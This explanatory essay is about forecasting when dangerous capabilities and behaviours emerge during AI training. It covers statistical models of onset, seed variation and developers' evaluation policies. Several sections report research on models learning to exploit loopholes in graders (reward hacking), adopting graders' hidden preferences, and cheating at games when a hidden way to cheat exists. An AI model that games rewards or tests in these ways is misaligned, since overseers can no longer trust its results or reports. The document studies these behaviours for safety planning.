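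The progress was steady because the examples contain a weak signal. Averaged over many examples, training adjusts the weights for the three relevant positions slightly differently from the weights for the other 47. In any small batch, noise hides this difference, but the noise changes direction from batch to batch and largely cancels out, while the difference accumulates. Accuracy barely changes until the relevant weights are clearly distinct from the rest, and then it rises fast.

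Barak and colleagues observed this by tracking the largest change in any one weight since the start of training. It grew while accuracy and loss were still flat, and it looked different when they trained a network on meaningless labels. They also proved that the same thing can happen without any randomness during training. In an idealised network that follows the average adjustment exactly, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time it takes to solve the problem. So a skill appearing suddenly is not evidence that chance determined when it appeared.

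Barak and colleagues also point out that running more copies at once doesn't speed up the first success in proportion to their number here, because none of them succeeds early. With a constant hazard, the first of ten runs to succeed would take a tenth of the average time. In the example where the average crossing is at checkpoint 15, the first crossing among five companies would come at about checkpoint 3 if the hazard were constant, but at about checkpoint 12.8 if the crossings were roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9 checkpoints.

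Like running copies, making the network wider reduced the learning time only up to a point. This is some evidence against the suggestion that extra attention heads help by searching independently, although the networks and tasks were different.

Initial weights may not dominate in language models as they do in the parity problem. In the parity problem, any batch of random strings is about as useful as any other. Real text contains rare documents, and whether they appear early or late in a run could matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work by Dodge and colleagues on adapting finished language models to new tasks, in which initial weights and data order contributed equally to the variation. The parity problem is also extreme because it gives no credit for partial success. Most dangerous skills have parts that are useful individually, so the loss or the scores might show progress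 much earlier.

### What happens while the loss is flat

Later research has looked for hidden progress in tasks a little closer to language. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to add each number in a list to the one before it. The loss barely moved between about step 50 and step 150, then dropped sharply. The share of the network's attention that went to the right numbers had already begun to rise during the flat period.

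They also changed how strongly the network attended to the right numbers. It learned sooner when they multiplied this attention by ten from the beginning, and took much longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. The strength of this attention was therefore a cause of the delay as well as a sign of progress.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a period can be long and still end abruptly. The paper's simplified network has to learn which item in a list matters and what to do with it. At first it attends equally to every item, so it learns very slowly what to do with the right one. Until it has learned that, attending more to the right item doesn't help. Eventually each kind of learning strengthens the other, and progress accelerates.

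Their equations for this process contain no chance, and they predict how long the flat period lasts. Simulations of the simplified network closely matched the prediction. For small transformers on a more realistic version of the task, the average length followed

steps = 0.76 × d^1.29 × (T/B)^0.80,

where T is the number of items in the list, B is how often the relevant item appears in it, and d is the number of values that describe each item. Doubling the length of the list makes the flat period about 1.7 times as long, and showing the relevant item twice as often shortens it by the same factor.

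The average onset can therefore be quite predictable for a given recipe, at least in artificial tasks. It can also shift a lot if the developer changes how often the data repeat something. But nobody has the equivalent of T, B and d for dangerous capabilities. Zucchet and colleagues also note that researchers can typically construct measures of hidden progress only after the ability has emerged. Gopalani and Hu, for example, could measure attention to the correct numbers because they knew which ones those were.

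*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) gives an account that leaves more room for luck during the run. The task is like using a phone book in which, say, ten people share each surname and a short code identifies the right one. A small transformer first learned which ten numbers belonged to each surname and guessed among them. Its loss then stayed flat, often for thousands of steps, until it learned to use the code.

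During the flat period, the weights were at a saddle, a point from which the loss decreases only in certain directions. The curvature along the way down was 500 to 1,000 times smaller than in the steepest direction. The weights seemed to wander. Successive movements had a similarity of about 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This similarity rose to about 0.8 when the loss began to fall.

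In this account, the waiting time depends on how long the parameters' random movement takes to align with a direction that lowers the loss. In nine settings with three seeds each, the coefficient of variation of the waiting time ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, with a median of 0.31. A waiting time made up of about ten independent, memoryless steps with equal average durations would also have a coefficient of 0.31.

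Three seeds give only a very rough estimate for each setting, but all nine settings together are fairly strong evidence against a constant hazard. If the hazard had been constant and the settings independent, the chance of every coefficient being 0.71 or lower would have been about 1% or less. The evidence is a little weaker than this because the settings shared three seeds and Sahasrabudhe left out settings in which any run failed to finish in time.

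Two other results count against the idea of a sudden lucky escape. Raising the size of each adjustment about sevenfold, which also makes training noisier, made the wait 3.6 times as long. More noise should have shortened the wait if the network needed a random kick to push it over a barrier. Sahasrabudhe also found a warning sign about halfway through the wait, on average, when shuffling the codes among the questions began to make the network's predictions worse. In one run with ten people per surname, average accuracy at about the halfway point was 15%, compared with 10% for guessing, although the network hadn't yet mastered any of the 200 surnames tested.

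The saddle account and the steady-progress account are closer than they appear, because small similarities between movements can add up. If every pair of movements during the flat period had a similarity of 0.04, the shared part would outweigh the random part after about 26 movements. Sahasrabudhe compared only consecutive movements, so it is unclear whether this happened. The accounts do differ on when the randomness arises. Barak and colleagues found it mostly in the initial weights, while wandering on a saddle would add more during training. Sahasrabudhe's seeds can't separate the two sources, but starting several runs from one checkpoint in the middle of the flat period could.

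In both accounts, a developer who knows only that the skill hasn't appeared has much less information than the network's weights contain. This suggests that a test for partial progress could give useful warning if somebody knew what to measure.

### Whether larger models vary less

The seeds may matter only because the models are small, and Zhao and colleagues have some evidence for this. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the Qwen model with half a billion weights split into two clusters, while every run of a version with 1.5 billion weights scored around chance or better. Similarly, some of the smaller Pythia models never learned to repeat the list, while all the larger ones did.

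But when the data contained a smaller share of MMLU questions, which made the task harder, runs of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model also split into clusters. (The detailed results for this model come from 20 seeds per mixture.) A larger model may therefore learn the old skills reliably, while luck still plays a similar role in skills that are barely within its reach.

In the grammar experiment, variation between runs even increased with network size. The three-layer networks all clustered around 70% because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. The six-layer networks were large enough to learn a rule properly, and the seed affected which one.

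There is very little evidence from models larger than these. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of Llama-2-7B by Madaan and colleagues, but the intermediate checkpoints from those runs aren't public. Zhao and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem can still vary considerably between seeds at larger scales. Llama-2-7B has seven billion weights, about 17 times as many as the largest PolyPythias model, but it is still far smaller than the most capable models of 2026.

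For dangerous capabilities, the skills a model can only just perform matter most, because the first model that can do something dangerous is, almost by definition, only just able to do it. If the pattern in the small experiments holds, the seed would affect these skills most, and the model's reliability at older skills would be little guide to how much the seed affects the newer ones.

A dangerous capability also usually combines many smaller skills. If every run eventually learns all of them, luck about when it learns each one partly averages out. Suppose a cyberattack requires 20 skills, which a run acquires independently, each at a normally distributed time with a mean of checkpoint 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The last skill then arrives at about checkpoint 15.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.3 for a single skill to about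 0.1 for the whole attack.

Luck about *whether* a run learns each skill has the opposite effect. If each run has a 95% chance of ever learning a given skill, only 36% of runs will learn all 20. Two runs of the same recipe could then easily differ in whether they can carry out the attack, even though they would agree on about 90% of the individual skills. In a real model the skills would not be independent, and a lucky start might speed up many of them at once, so less of the luck about timing would average out.

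## Chance discovery of behaviours in reinforcement learning

In pre-training, every run of a recipe uses the same text, whatever the model does with it. In reinforcement learning, a program can reward only the attempts the model happens to make, so chance could make a behaviour appear early or delay it for a long time. This is the strongest argument for treating the appearance of a new behaviour as a random hazard.

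### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a behaviour appears in one attempt in a million, and the model makes 2,560 attempts per training step. The behaviour then has about a 0.26% chance of appearing in a given step, so the average wait is about 390 steps. If the attempts are independent and the model doesn't change, the wait has a geometric distribution, as *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes for a model's first success. This is the discrete version of the exponential distribution, so it is also memoryless, with a standard deviation almost as large as its mean. One run in ten would produce the behaviour within about 41 steps, and another one in ten would take more than about 900.

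If the behaviour appears in one attempt in a thousand, the model produces it two or three times per step on average. About 92% of runs would then produce it in the first step, so chance would hardly affect when it first appears.

Luck matters most for behaviours within a fairly narrow range of frequencies. In 400 steps the model makes about a million attempts. A behaviour that occurs in one in ten million attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once, and one that occurs in 1 in 440,000 has a 90% chance. Making a hundred times as many attempts shifts this range to behaviours a hundred times rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

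The wait for a first success is memoryless because failed attempts leave no record. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to press coloured buttons in the right order. With one passcode, it succeeded in 60% of attempts before training, and training raised this to 100% within eight updates. With another, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. A person who wrote down the failed codes would get closer to the answer with every attempt, but the model kept sampling without ruling out the codes it had already tried.

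Most of the experiments below use the GRPO algorithm or a variant of it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that group. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. The model never received a reward or learned the task with any of them, even though the researchers ran two of the methods for about five times as long as the others. When they made the task easy enough for the model to succeed about 20% of the time at the start, every method they tried worked.

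### How the odds change during training

The geometric distribution assumes a fixed model, but training changes the model at every step. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a task in which the model must choose the right action several times in a row. If the task takes six actions and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the task once in a million attempts. If training on other tasks raises the 10% to 20%, the chance of completing all six becomes 64 times as large, and the average wait falls from 390 training steps to less than seven. The hazard would rise steeply even though the model had never completed the task.

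Something similar may happen before reward hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) describe a precursor that models learn before any hacking is visible. It includes the ability to predict what the grader will accept. A model with that ability presumably has a higher hazard of starting to hack than one without it.

The hazard can also fall. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a rare alternative that goes unrewarded tends to become rarer. If the one-in-a-million chance halved every 200 steps, only about half of all runs would ever produce the behaviour. A decline of this size is realistic for small models. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 200 steps of training reduced a model's probability of taking a rare but useful action by between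 a quarter and a half.

### How many successes a run needs

The onset of a behaviour is the training step at which it reaches a stated frequency, so it reflects both when the behaviour first succeeds and how quickly it spreads afterwards. The randomness of the onset depends on how much each success raises the probability of the behaviour.

Suppose every success multiplies the behaviour's frequency by g. The average wait for the first success is 390 steps, the next wait averages 390/g, the one after that 390/g², and so on. Each wait has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. Adding up the means and the variances gives a total with

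coefficient of variation = √((g − 1)/(g + 1)).

If each success makes the behaviour ten times as frequent, the total averages about 430 steps and the coefficient is 0.90. Nearly all of that time passes before the first success, so a constant hazard describes the process well. If each success adds only 20%, the total averages about 2,300 steps and the coefficient is 0.30, because the run needs many successes and the random variation in the waits between them partly averages out.

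Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how many successes their models needed to learn a behaviour. They trained small models on millions of text games in which, for example, a key opens a chest four times out of five. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works, so after two failures, switching tools is usually better. The researchers controlled how often the games showed this switch, then tested whether models would learn it through reinforcement learning for nine pairs of obstacle and tool.

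Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine pairs, 53 learned it for all of them, and only 19 learned it for some. The best predictor of which runs learned the switch was the expected number of groups containing at least one successful switch. The researchers could calculate this from the starting model before training. The table compares the curve they fitted to 400 runs with two simpler possibilities.

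| Expected successful groups | Runs that took off (fitted curve) | Constant hazard with the same midpoint | Every run needs exactly 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | Practically 0% |
| 35 | 50% | 50% | About 50% |
| 80 | 90% | 79% | Practically 100% |

One successful group was clearly not enough to make a run take off. When ten were expected, practically every run should have had at least one, but only a tenth of the runs took off. The fitted curve is steeper than a constant hazard would give and much less steep than a fixed requirement would give. If we measure time by the expected number of successful groups, the time to takeoff has a coefficient of variation of about 0.68. Some of that variation must come from differences in starting models and settings across the 400 runs.

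The same researchers also ran an experiment that bears directly on memorylessness, although they designed it for another purpose. They divided a fixed training budget among one or more runs, each starting from the original model. If the hazard were constant, the number of runs would not affect the chance of takeoff. With one run, 9 of 10 seeds took off, compared with 7 with two runs, 5 with four and 3 with eight. The numbers are small, but they suggest that runs made progress before they took off and that restarting lost that progress.

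Other experiments point to even larger numbers of successes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with another language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept empty or meaningless answers. In a preliminary training stage, they planted 14 kinds of bad answer at different frequencies. They then calculated each kind's exposure, the expected number of times per step that the model would produce it and get a reward. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the grader, it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset, which they dated from a sustained rise of five percentage points. The model had received between 234 and 804 rewards for each kind before its onset.

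If a run needed 234 independent rewards that arrived at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the total wait would be only about 7% of its mean. In one run without planted answers, the model produced five answers of these kinds in 76,800 attempts, and no exploitation followed.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes slow growth in an even simpler setting. The company, which sells computing for AI training, secretly rewarded a model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still just below half at step 100.

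Prime Intellect concludes that no behaviour is too rare for reinforcement learning to find. That goes well beyond these results, since "Tuesday" had a starting frequency of 0.16%, which is 1,600 times as common as one in a million. With 128 attempts per step, the model would have used "Tuesday" about once every five steps from the start, so waiting for the first appearance can explain very little of the delay. The starting frequencies are also uncertain. If they were measured on 640 stories, as the percentages suggest, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

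### Predicting the onset of reward hacking

To measure how much luck affects onset, researchers have to repeat the same recipe. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this in *SimHack*, with 325 runs of 33 recipes. They trained two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, to solve programming problems in environments with a known loophole. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts involved reward hacking.

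The frequency of hacking before training didn't determine the onset. A model that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach the point of hacking half the time. With the same starting model, the researchers could also shift the onset considerably by changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem or the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

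They therefore tried to predict the distribution of onsets for a recipe, using a simulator much simpler than a language model. For each programming problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it samples attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to which attempts earned rewards. A hack that succeeds on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers estimated the strength of these effects from ten real runs of the smaller model.

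They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. The median simulated onset differed from the real median by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they repeatedly split the ten real runs in half and used one half's median to predict the other's. The average error was 23.5%, so the simulator predicted onset more accurately than five real runs of the same recipe did.

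One recipe, which had a lower learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate because their errors on it were exactly zero. This is probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts in most of its runs, and Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

Both halves of the real runs used the same training recipe, so the 26.9% error is a measure of luck. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, it corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 0.4. A constant hazard from the first step would have given errors close to 100%. Luck therefore had a substantial effect on when hacking took over, but much less than it would have had under a constant hazard.

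These results show how an onset can be random in any one run while its distribution across runs is predictable. A developer could know a recipe's median onset to within about 11% and still be wrong by 40% about the next run. The simulator can't predict an individual run more accurately than that, because it has no information about which attempts the model will happen to make. It predicts the median better than five real runs do because five runs are a small sample, while the simulator can generate as many as needed.

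For safety, though, the earliest onsets matter more than the median because they bring the worst surprises. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, and used a score that penalises late predictions more heavily. The simulator and the five real runs scored almost the same, at 7.9% and 8.3%, and the simulator did worse on three of the seven informative recipes.

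The repeated runs may also understate the role of chance. Deng and colleagues treat the order of the problems as part of the recipe, so runs of one recipe all used the same order. The runs also started from the same pre-trained model, so they don't capture the differences between pre-training seeds described earlier.

The predictions were accurate enough to help delay hacking. The researchers used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, and in real runs hacking began 96.6% later, on average, than with four ordinary orders. The ordinary orders included one that started with the easiest problems, a common practice that seemed to make hacking begin earlier.

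The simulator is least suited to the one-in-a-million case. It requires an estimate of how often the model hacks before training, which Deng and colleagues made from about a thousand attempts at each of 992 problems. If a hack never appears in those attempts, the simulator has to start from an arbitrary small probability. It also uses earlier runs in which hacking occurred to learn how hacking spreads. A developer could use it to predict when a known behaviour will take over, but it would be much less help with a behaviour nobody has seen.

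### Runs in which hacking never takes over

In several other experiments, the onset varied widely or never came. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a grader a hidden preference, such as for certain words or for self-praise. They tried four preferences on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the onset came between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never came, they suspect because the model rarely produced the preferred feature. Onset was earlier for features that tended to accompany good answers, because training for good answers also made those features more common. But they ran each combination only once, so some of the variation could be luck.

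In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train eight models on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole, and only two learned to exploit it. The researchers then gave the other models preliminary training on example solutions, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Several then learned to hack within 100 steps, although one model with eight billion weights still didn't. In a separate test with three small models, hacking began earlier when a larger share of the examples were hacks, even with the total number of examples held constant. The training recipe had a large effect here, as it did in SimHack.

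Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, also found reward hacking harder to produce than they had expected. *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another.

As in pre-training, average performance can be stable even if luck affects individual behaviours. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), models with 32 billion weights learned to program through reinforcement learning. After 6,000 steps, their average accuracy had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point across three seeds.

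### From reward hacking to dangerous capabilities

The models in the hacking experiments above were all small compared with the most capable ones, and most of the tasks were coding or mathematics with loopholes the researchers knew about. The closest public evidence from more capable models doesn't involve training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games in a row with a hidden way to cheat. Three of the five models cheated at some point, often only after several games, and then almost always cheated again. This resembles discovery followed by amplification, but the models could remember the earlier games, and their weights never changed.

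A more basic limitation is that reward hacking is an inclination rather than a capability. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, self-praise took 478 steps to take hold on one set of tasks, yet the original model praised its own answers in 95% of trials when directly asked to. The model could do it from the start, but started doing it unprompted only after training.

Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities ask the model to attempt the task, so much of the randomness in when reward hacking begins should disappear when they measure capability. It would remain for a skill that the model almost never manages even when it tries, such as a long cyberattack in which every step has to work. The switching experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues are closer to this case because their models had to learn when to make a useful move, but the largest model had only 85 million weights.

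Amplification also requires a reward. If a developer trains a model on cyber exercises, a rare successful attack could earn a reward and quickly become common. If the skill comes from general improvement, as Anthropic believes it did for Claude Opus 5, no single lucky attempt causes it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that lucky discoveries account for many new skills. It found that GRPO mostly made already likely solutions more likely and did little for rare ones, although a different training method or a larger budget could change that.

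There may also be many ways to cause the same harm. Suppose a thousand methods of attack would each work, and the model tries each one once in a million attempts. It would then try one of the thousand once in every thousand attempts, or two or three times per step. The first successful attack would come almost immediately in every run, and luck would mostly determine which method it used.

A developer can check whether luck matters for a capability by measuring how often the model succeeds at it before reinforcement learning begins. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million, the same chance requires about three million attempts, 30 times the limit that Hu and colleagues set for each question in PassUntil.

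## What counts as an estimate

At checkpoint 10 of the running example, the developer has ten scores, rising from 4 to 40, and ten verdicts of "not yet". An analyst who assumes a constant hazard will use the verdicts to estimate its rate, while one who thinks the score is climbing towards the line will use the scores to estimate how far it is from the line and how fast it is rising.

### Estimating a rate

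The usual estimate of a constant hazard is the number of crossings divided by the exposure, which is the total amount of training during which a crossing could have happened. If a developer's last five runs spent a combined 60 checkpoints below the line, and three of the runs then crossed it, the estimate is 3/60, or 0.05 per checkpoint. How the 60 checkpoints were divided among the runs doesn't matter, because a constant hazard is the same at every checkpoint.

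The running example has an exposure of ten checkpoints and no events, so the estimate is zero. That is no use for planning, but the record still gives an upper limit. Let p be the chance of a crossing in each interval. The chance of getting through all ten intervals is then (1 − p)^10. If p were 50%, a clean record like this would turn up only about once in a thousand runs, so 50% is hard to believe. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep is the solution of

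(1 − p)^10 = 0.05,

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n for n clean intervals. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. For ten checkpoints the rule gives 30%, which is a little too high because p isn't small. For a hundred it gives 3%, close to the exact limit of 2.95%.

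The limit says very little about the rest of the run. At 26% per checkpoint, the chance of a crossing somewhere in the ten remaining checkpoints is 95%. So even after ten clean checkpoints, someone who assumes a constant hazard can't rule out that a crossing in the next ten is nearly certain. Bringing the limit down to 1% per checkpoint would take about 300 clean checkpoints, or 15 complete runs. (It would also be wrong to read the limit as a 95% chance that p is below 26%. A statement like that needs a prior, meaning an opinion about p from before the run.)

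### Estimating a distance and a speed

An estimate under the threshold framing requires the distance to the threshold, the average gain per checkpoint and the noise in those gains. If a score is 20 points below the threshold and rises by an average of 4 points per checkpoint, it should reach the threshold in about five checkpoints.

If the gains vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, the first-passage formula gives a margin of 1.1 checkpoints either way. To cross before checkpoint 11, the model would have to gain 20 points in one interval, which is eight standard deviations above the average gain, so there is practically no risk at the next checkpoint.

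This calculation assumes that the developer knows the slope and the noise exactly. Estimating the slope from ten gains with a standard deviation of 2 gives a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points. Including this uncertainty widens the margin from 1.1 checkpoints to 1.4. The estimate of the noise is even less certain, since the true standard deviation could reasonably be anything from 1.4 to 3.7. But even at 3.7, the chance of a crossing before checkpoint 11 is less than one in 10,000.

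One analyst can therefore say only that the risk at the next checkpoint is below 26%, while the other calls it negligible. They differ because the other analyst uses the scores, which the pass/fail record omits, and assumes that scores don't jump. A run stuck at 4 and a run that has climbed to 56 would both have ten clean verdicts and so get the same 26% limit, although the run at 56 will probably cross the threshold before the next checkpoint.

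### Ten checkpoints of one run

The formula (1 − p)^10 treats the ten intervals as independent trials. That is correct if the hazard is constant, but it may not be. If a model keeps every skill it gains and is below the threshold at checkpoint 10, it must also have been below the threshold at checkpoints 1 to 9, so those nine results add no information to the tenth.

Counting runs is then better. One run that stays clean through checkpoint 10 gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of the recipe's runs that cross by then, which is very little information. If ten runs with different seeds all stayed clean through checkpoint 10, the limit would be 26%. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the result no longer depends on how the hazard changes during a run.

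Testing more often doesn't solve the problem. A developer who tested twice as often over the same stretch of training would have 20 clean tests and an upper limit of 14% per test. But each test would cover half as much training, so the limit for the original interval would still be 26%. A limit per test therefore means little unless the developer also states how much training separates the tests.

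People who fit trends can make a similar mistake. Standard methods for fitting a straight line treat each score's deviation from the line as a separate error. If that were true here, with errors of 2 points, the ten scores would fix the slope to within about 0.2 points per checkpoint and the crossing to within about half a checkpoint. But a model that learns unusually fast between checkpoints 3 and 4 will probably still be ahead at checkpoint 10. When deviations carry over like this, the correct margins are 0.6 points per checkpoint for the slope and 1.4 checkpoints for the crossing. Errors are separate when the noise comes from the test rather than from learning. A developer could find out how much of the noise comes from the test by evaluating the same checkpoint several times.

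### When the trend is wrong

All these margins depend on the line being in the right place and the score measuring what the model can do. If the line is misplaced, the forecast will be wrong no matter how smooth the scores are.

A test that underestimates the model is harder to notice. Suppose the testers' prompts and tools bring out only 80% of the model's ability, so a recorded score of 48 means a true score of 60. The model will reach the line at checkpoint 12, three checkpoints earlier than forecast, but the recorded scores will still rise at a constant rate. Developers can reduce this error by trying harder to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI's policy, for example, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and Microsoft's includes further training on the skill under test. METR found commitments of this kind in seven of the twelve policies it compared.

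Progress can also be hidden, as it was in the parity experiments. If a model scores 2 at each of ten checkpoints, the fitted slope is zero and the trend never reaches the line. The rate is then the safer estimate because the 26% limit, though vague, allows for a skill that is about to appear.

### Combining the two kinds of estimate

The repeated runs of small models showed that the seed can affect whether and when a run learns a skill. An estimate that allows for both effects combines q, the share of a recipe's runs that ever acquire the skill at a given scale, with G(c), the share of those successful runs that have crossed the line by checkpoint c. The chance that a new run crosses by checkpoint c is q × G(c).

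Suppose a developer trains many small models at three scales, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and 6%, 20% and 50% of the runs acquire the skill. The odds of success are about 1 to 16, then 1 to 4, then 1 to 1, roughly quadrupling each time. If they quadruple again, q will be 80% at the next scale. Suppose also that successful runs at that scale cross at checkpoint 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 checkpoints. The table compares this estimate with a constant hazard that has the same mean.

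| Chance of having crossed by | Combined estimate | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 10 | 0.3% | 49% |
| Checkpoint 15 | 40% | 63% |
| Checkpoint 20 | 80% | 74% |

The two estimates nearly agree about the whole run, but they would lead to very different testing schedules for its first half.

A combined estimate needs a lot of data. If six out of ten runs acquire the skill, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from 26% to 88%. If the six crossing points have a standard deviation of 1.9 checkpoints, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 1.2 to 4.7. A run that stops at checkpoint 20 without the skill is also ambiguous, because it might have crossed at checkpoint 22 if training had continued. Zhao and colleagues could train hundreds of seeds only because their models were tiny, and their counting task shows that q doesn't always rise with size. Nobody seems to have published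 an estimate of either q or G for a dangerous capability at any scale.

Once the new run has scores, they should usually count for more than scores from the other runs. Ten scores that climb steadily to 40 are good evidence that this run is acquiring the skill, and their slope predicts the crossing better than the average of smaller models does. If the scores are still flat at checkpoint 10, the developer must rely mostly on q and G.

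### Allowing for tests that miss things

The preprint *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* uses a threshold and a rate in the same model. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10. An AI system's true level rises over time, and each test can show that the system has reached a particular level. Tests aimed above the true level always fail. The estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, so it can be too low but never too high.

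The quality of the tests at each level is a sensitivity rate. If the rate is a constant, k, and the system's true level is x units past the line, the chance that the tests have still not revealed the crossing is

exp(−k × x).

This is the survival function for a constant hazard, with distance past the line in place of training.

In one example, the line is at 5 and the true level rises by one unit per time step. The reported results match sensitivity rates of 2 for a strong set of tests and 0.5 for a weak one. On average, the strong tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps late and the weak tests 1.5 steps late. When the system reaches level 10, the chance that the weak tests have still not detected the crossing is just under 10%.

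In a second example, the tests are equally good up to level 6, but above that the sensitivity rate drops to 0.1. The weak tests have a 40% chance of missing the crossing, but their average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average includes only the crossings they detect. A developer who judged tests by their average delay would think the weaker testing was an improvement.

In these examples, the capability rises on a fixed schedule and only its detection is random. Yet the wait between the crossing and its detection is memoryless wherever the sensitivity is constant. A hazard estimated from the dates on which developers announced dangerous capabilities could therefore partly reflect how the tests detect capabilities rather than how the models acquire them.

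The preprint recommends dividing a testing budget between tests near the system's current level and tests for more severe dangers. Developers who test only near the current level will increasingly underestimate danger as systems improve. Those who test only for the more severe dangers may see no trend towards them, and so have little time to prepare. The preprint also warns that forecasters who rely heavily on past trends will be late to predict a change of pace. It concludes that results from real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, can't simply be converted into sensitivity rates.

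### What developers' rules assume

A fixed interval between evaluations suits a constant hazard, such as the standby pump's. Under the threshold framing, the interval should shrink as the score approaches the threshold. In the running example, the developer could skip checkpoint 11 at practically no risk, but the chance that the score crosses the threshold before checkpoint 13 is about 3%, so testing should become more frequent by then.

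METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most capable ones, contains both kinds of rule. Once a company's models pass certain benchmark scores, it must fully evaluate any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute.) It must also do a full evaluation every six months, because better tools and prompts can improve a model after training.

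The fourfold rule is safe only if capability rises slowly compared with compute. If a score gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold increase adds about 6 points. In the running example, the score rises in proportion to compute, so a fourfold increase takes it from 20 at checkpoint 5 to 80 at checkpoint 20, well past the line.

The template's other provisions follow the threshold framing. Companies use scaling laws to forecast how much compute would take a model past a threshold, and they publish early-warning scores below which they are confident that a model isn't dangerous. If the early-warning score in the running example were 50, the model would have to gain more than 10 points in one interval to get from below 50 to above 60 without a warning. With noise of 2, the chance of such a gain is about one in a thousand. The 10-point margin would not protect against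 a skill that appears all at once.

Anthropic's earlier policy, which METR's comparison quotes, also had triggers of a fourfold increase in effective compute and six months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Without that detail, it is hard to extrapolate to a threshold.

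OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, relies more on forecasts. It covers any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint to evaluate. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework. According to the same post, OpenAI found on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra*, published more than three weeks later, on 1 September, reports that after further evaluations the company believed Astra did meet the threshold. We can't tell from either date when during training the model reached it.

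The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows triggers based on time, training compute or stage of development, among others. It also requires companies to act if they can reasonably foresee that risks will soon become unacceptable, and they can foresee this only with some kind of forecast.

A newer proposal would place the thresholds on the loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error whose logarithm is the average loss. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set shared capability thresholds. Scaling laws predict loss better than they predict any other quantity, so developers could probably forecast quite well when a model would reach a given loss.

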